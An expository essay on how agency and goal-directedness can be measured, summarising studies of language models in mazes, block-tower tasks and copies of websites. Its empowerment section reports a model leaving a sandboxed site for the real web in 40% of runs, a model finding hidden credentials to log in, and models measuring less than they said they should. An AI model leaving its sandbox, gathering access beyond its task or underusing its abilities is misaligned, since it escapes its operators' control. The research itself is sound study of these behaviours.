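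Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice in one grid, each of which can see what the other does. If they compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, so the causal graph contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but these require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that a failure to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

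They mainly conclude that a score describes how well the model we use fits the system, and that several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They accept such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many agents, without first defining the goals.

### Relative but not arbitrary

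Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger walking forward through a train that travels at thirty metres per second might be moving at one metre per second relative to the train and thirty-one relative to the ground. Velocity is still objective, because once we have chosen a frame we can be wrong about the velocity, and a simple rule converts velocities from one frame to another. Some facts, such as whether two passengers bump into each other, don't depend on the frame.

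Agency could be relative in the same harmless way, but nobody has found the rule for converting one frame to another. Jørgensen and colleagues provide part of it, for frames that differ in their level of detail. They count a coarse causal model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if combining several variables into one preserves the causal relationships. *Discovering Agents* had described the actor and the critic in a learning system both as two agents and as one, without explaining why the second description was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model, so we don't have to choose between them.

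When frames aren't related in this way, we can compare how well they predict, as we did with the doubling map. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing a frame, but leave its development to future work. Even with this principle, we still have to decide what to predict and how much calculation to allow. An observer who could track every particle in a mouse would predict its behaviour perfectly without referring to a goal such as finding cheese. For that observer, the intentional stance would only shorten the calculation.

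Those who want an objective criterion therefore have to show that every reasonable choice of language, utilities and model of mistakes gives the same answer in clear cases. A cat should always count as more goal-directed than a double pendulum, even if the thermostat's rank varies. So far, they have tested their measures mostly on small grids, with goals they chose themselves. *Agents and Devices* also leaves open how well its results match human judgement.

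Those who hold that agency depends on arbitrary choices need to produce two frames that predict equally well, with similar effort, but classify a clear case differently. The thermostat is not a clear case, because people already disagree about whether it is an agent. The upper rod of the pendulum doesn't meet the requirement either, because the frame that makes it look like an agent leaves out half of what determines its motion.

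## What the criteria say about language-model agents

We can give a language model a goal in words, which we can't do with a bacterium or a pendulum. Researchers have used this to test how well models pursue a goal, how fully they use their abilities and how much they influence their surroundings. In these experiments the goal comes from the prompt, so we learn little from them about whether a model has goals of its own.

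### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, steer a marker through a grid to a goal. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, with the walls, the goal and the marker, and the model answered up, down, left or right. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops.

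On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves followed a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The share was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in full mazes. Random moves in a full maze would have scored 25%, because each square has only one right move.

The model may have done worse on harder grids because it lacked the ability, so the researchers also changed the grids without making them harder. They reflected, rotated and transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to success or accuracy. The swap matters most because the model then had to head for what would otherwise have been its starting point. A ball in a bowl would fail this test because it rolls to the bottom whichever place we name as the goal.

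Another set of grids contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys open doors even when the grid had no door.

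This doesn't show that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. We could tell it that every key it collects adds ten steps and see whether it starts to avoid them. If it kept moving towards keys anyway, the attraction would look more like a habit than a goal.

### Reading the map from the activations

In the same study, Arghal and colleagues looked for the grid inside the model. They trained small networks, called probes, to identify what each square contained from the model's activations, the numbers it computes in successive layers as it processes text. The better kind of probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. On grids 11 squares wide, it was right about 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The better probe missed many walls, but its best guesses for the goal and the marker were on average less than two squares off.

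The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were right according to the map, but about 87% were right on the true grid. The decoded map therefore predicted the model's behaviour less well than the true grid did, whereas we would expect the opposite if the model steered by that map. Arghal and colleagues think the probe loses information because it outputs a single position when the activations specify only a rough area. The match improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but each extra candidate can also make more moves count as right.

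Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a good reason to look inside a model, since an agent with a bad map and an agent with no goal may take equally odd routes. But some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. The map also failed to account for many good moves. Depending on the size of the grid, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right on the true grid.

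The model wrote out some reasoning before each move. Afterward, the map was harder to decode (accuracy fell from 75% to 60%), but the next move was easier to predict (accuracy rose from 41.5% to 66.5%). At best, a probe predicted five moves in a row 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do this about 0.1% of the time, but predicting a straight line would probably do better than random guessing.

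Finally, the researchers tried to change the model's move by copying in activations from a run in which the goal or the marker was elsewhere. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together did change it, but copying every layer's activations for the text of the grid is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. The activations contain information about the grid, but this experiment doesn't show that the decoded map guides the moves.

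GPT-OSS-20B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the researchers ran it at a low reasoning setting because it otherwise failed to finish on hard grids. When they hid squares until the marker came near them, the model retraced its steps and entered known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes in an informal check. These figures do not establish a limit on what newer models can do.

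### Using the abilities it has

A low score in a maze may mean that a model can't find the way or that it isn't trying hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}},$$

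where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from a set of blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures accurately enough, when measuring is its only task, that its towers would average 17.4 cm. If its actual towers average 16.8 cm, its score is $(16.8-15)/(17.4-15)=0.75$.

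Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements of block heights when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before building its towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest overall, though apparently short of 1 on the tasks that required measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

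The goal-directedness score differed from ability. No model was perfect at planning and building two towers of equal height while random errors disturbed its actions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on this task. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, yet did no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in a similar order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

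A low score is harder to interpret. A model may be able to do each step separately but lack the ability to combine them. Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that the models nearly always understood how to approach the task. They also note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops early may therefore be pursuing a short answer as well as height.

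The formula also assumes that the system has abilities it could use or leave unused. A double pendulum has none, so full use of its abilities gives the same result as random behaviour, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The study left out models trained to reason at length because they often made up the environment's responses. Newer models have since replaced all eight it tested, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest, but the method applies equally well to later models.

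### Empowerment from transcripts

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures an agent's influence without using any goal. It estimates effective empowerment, which is how much information a model's actual actions carry about later states. Counting states directly doesn't work with text, because differently worded sentences may describe the same state. Song and colleagues therefore trained a network to distinguish the real continuation of a run from states in other runs, with and without knowledge of the action. The more that knowing the action helps the network, the more information the action carries about later states.

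The estimates agreed well with the true values in small text games, where the true values can be calculated. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods. The rules and the model were the same in both conditions, so the drop came from how the model used its options.

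Song and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the four kinds of site, with coefficients between 0.83 and 0.94, though each coefficient is based on only four models. On the shopping site there was no clear relation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with −0.04 to 0.16 for simpler measures of variety.

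The reward was also higher when a model took fewer steps. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17.1% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14.2%, but o3 took more steps, so its reward was lower. Its empowerment was also much lower, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. Ranking the two models by completion rate alone would put o3 first.

Qwen did poorly on the same site but had surprisingly high empowerment there. In 40% of its runs, it left the copy for outside websites such as the real Reddit, which gave it many new pages to visit but didn't help with the task. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", but it isn't good evidence that Qwen had a goal of escaping, because it may just have entered a familiar address.

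The failure was worse in a customer-service test, where three sizes of Qwen2.5 handled requests by calling tools, such as functions that look up or change an order. For airline requests, the larger models had higher empowerment and higher reward. For retail requests, where every model passed at most 7% of tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented many invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. Their actions affected what they saw next only by determining which error came up.

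### The same model with and without tools

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, tools determine both which actions a model can take and what it can observe. Suppose a program keeps or deletes each of ten files according to a model's replies. The model can then produce $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of kept and deleted files. Without the program, the files would stay as they are unless someone acted on the replies, even though the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same in both cases.

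| Criterion, applied to the files | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 1 | 1,024 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Average success when we name an arrangement | 1 in 1,024 | Up to 100%, if it follows the request |
| Adaptation | No effects to adapt to | Yes, if it changes its commands when their effects change |
| Causal model | It may know what deleting does | The same knowledge, now usable |
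| Goal as the best explanation | No evidence either way | Possible evidence, if its deletions fit a goal |
| A norm of its own | Not shown | Still not shown |

Adding the tool changes the first two rows, whatever the model does with it. The next rows depend on how the model behaves, and the last doesn't change at all. A program that deletes files at random would also have 1,024 reachable states if given the same tool, but its average success would still be 1 in 1,024.

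The count changes again if we include the text itself. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible 100-token replies, or about 1,560 bits. By that count, a chatbot without tools has far more options than the ten files offer, and so does a program that prints random tokens.

To study how a model gains access, Song and colleagues also changed one of the websites so that the model had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step, but in none of 20 runs without this memory. Its weights were the same in both conditions. Entering a valid password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.154 bits, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment can't.

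Song and colleagues present this as a way to detect power-seeking. It may well flag moments when a model gains access that its operators should know about. But the model needed to log in to complete its tasks, so the result shows that it could obtain and use access, but doesn't show that it sought access for any other reason.

### Sampling noise

A language model's temperature setting affects its choices. If the model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable option.

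In a simple example, a model is at a junction in a maze, where left leads to the goal and right to a dead end. At temperature 1, it goes left nine times in ten. Each move leads to a different square, so the information the action carries into the next state equals the randomness of the action. The last column gives the model's maximum entropy goal-directedness score for pursuing the goal.

| Temperature | Chance of going left | Effective empowerment over one step | Score for pursuing the goal |
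|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 bits | 0.69 nats |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.10 bits | 0.63 nats |
| 1 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.37 nats |
| 2 | 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.13 nats |

As the sampling temperature rises, the model reaches its goal less often, but its effective empowerment goes up. This happens because mutual information removes noise that enters after the action, such as a slipping wheel, but not noise that helps select the action. Song and colleagues say that empowerment, unlike measures of variety, shows whether actions reliably steer towards different outcomes, but this holds only if the model selects its actions for their outcomes. Over longer periods, noise can lower effective empowerment, because later random moves undo the effect of earlier ones.

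The number of reachable states is the same at every sampling temperature if we count what the model could do instead of what it will do.

In the maze experiment, run at a temperature of 0.7, the model's moves varied more between runs on larger grids and grids with more walls, where it also made more mistakes. Arghal and colleagues measured this variation by repeating runs, because the model had usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning and gave it a probability close to 1. Most of the variation therefore arose during the reasoning. The greater variation on harder grids looks like uncertainty about the route rather than a wider range of choices.

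We can also remove the randomness without changing the model. Computers usually produce random numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number called a seed. If we run the model under identical conditions with the same seed, it should produce the same text. The apparent choice disappears once we include the seed in the state, just as it does in the doubling map once we include the second digit.

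### Working definitions in AI research

AI developers usually need a definition that tells them what to build or test, so they tend to ask what a system does for its user. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Both definitions include acting without constant help, but neither requires the system to have chosen its task or mentions how it would respond if its actions had different effects.

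Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals (which somebody else may set) through planning over several steps, and keep an updated record of the environment's state. Bent grades systems that meet these requirements by their environmental interaction, goal complexity, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Simple chatbots do not meet the requirements, while language models with tools are borderline and may meet them if they keep track of the state and use their tools to pursue goals.

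Bent deliberately calls this "agenticness", leaving "agency" to philosophers. It is still hard to say which systems qualify. Bent excludes expert systems with fixed rules partly because they don't learn, but includes a robot vacuum cleaner that, as Bent describes it, can't improve with experience either.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* modifies the definition in *Discovering Agents*. It requires a system to act towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. On the paper's scale, a language model adapts within a conversation but represents only correlations, whereas a self-driving car represents the effects of its actions. The system needs freedom only in choosing the means to its objective, so this definition also doesn't require it to have a norm of its own.

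Lassiter and Bent keep the five graded dimensions and collect ways to measure them. One navigation score counts each successful trip as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so reaching a goal in 20 steps when 10 would be enough earns half a point. Another score adds 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts half a point for ignoring a better tool and a whole point for misusing one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. These are useful measures of capability, but the lift that takes passengers to the floor they choose would score almost perfectly on the first.

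Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough for agency. They require an agent to act on its own beliefs and desires, to choose actions that follow rationally from them, and to act in ways that an observer can explain by them. These criteria include the inner states that the developers' definitions leave out. To measure agency in this sense, however, they use empowerment calculated from what the agent believes its actions will do.

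Wilson and colleagues test a simulated agent in a small maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left or right, after which it is trapped, or first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Its empowerment is 1 bit at the start, because left and right have the same odds of cheese or shock, while visiting the cue has a different result. After the agent sees the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and empowerment rises to about 1.58 bits. Once the agent is trapped, empowerment falls to zero, even if it has found the cheese. Wilson and colleagues treat these values as signs of intermediate, high and low agency.
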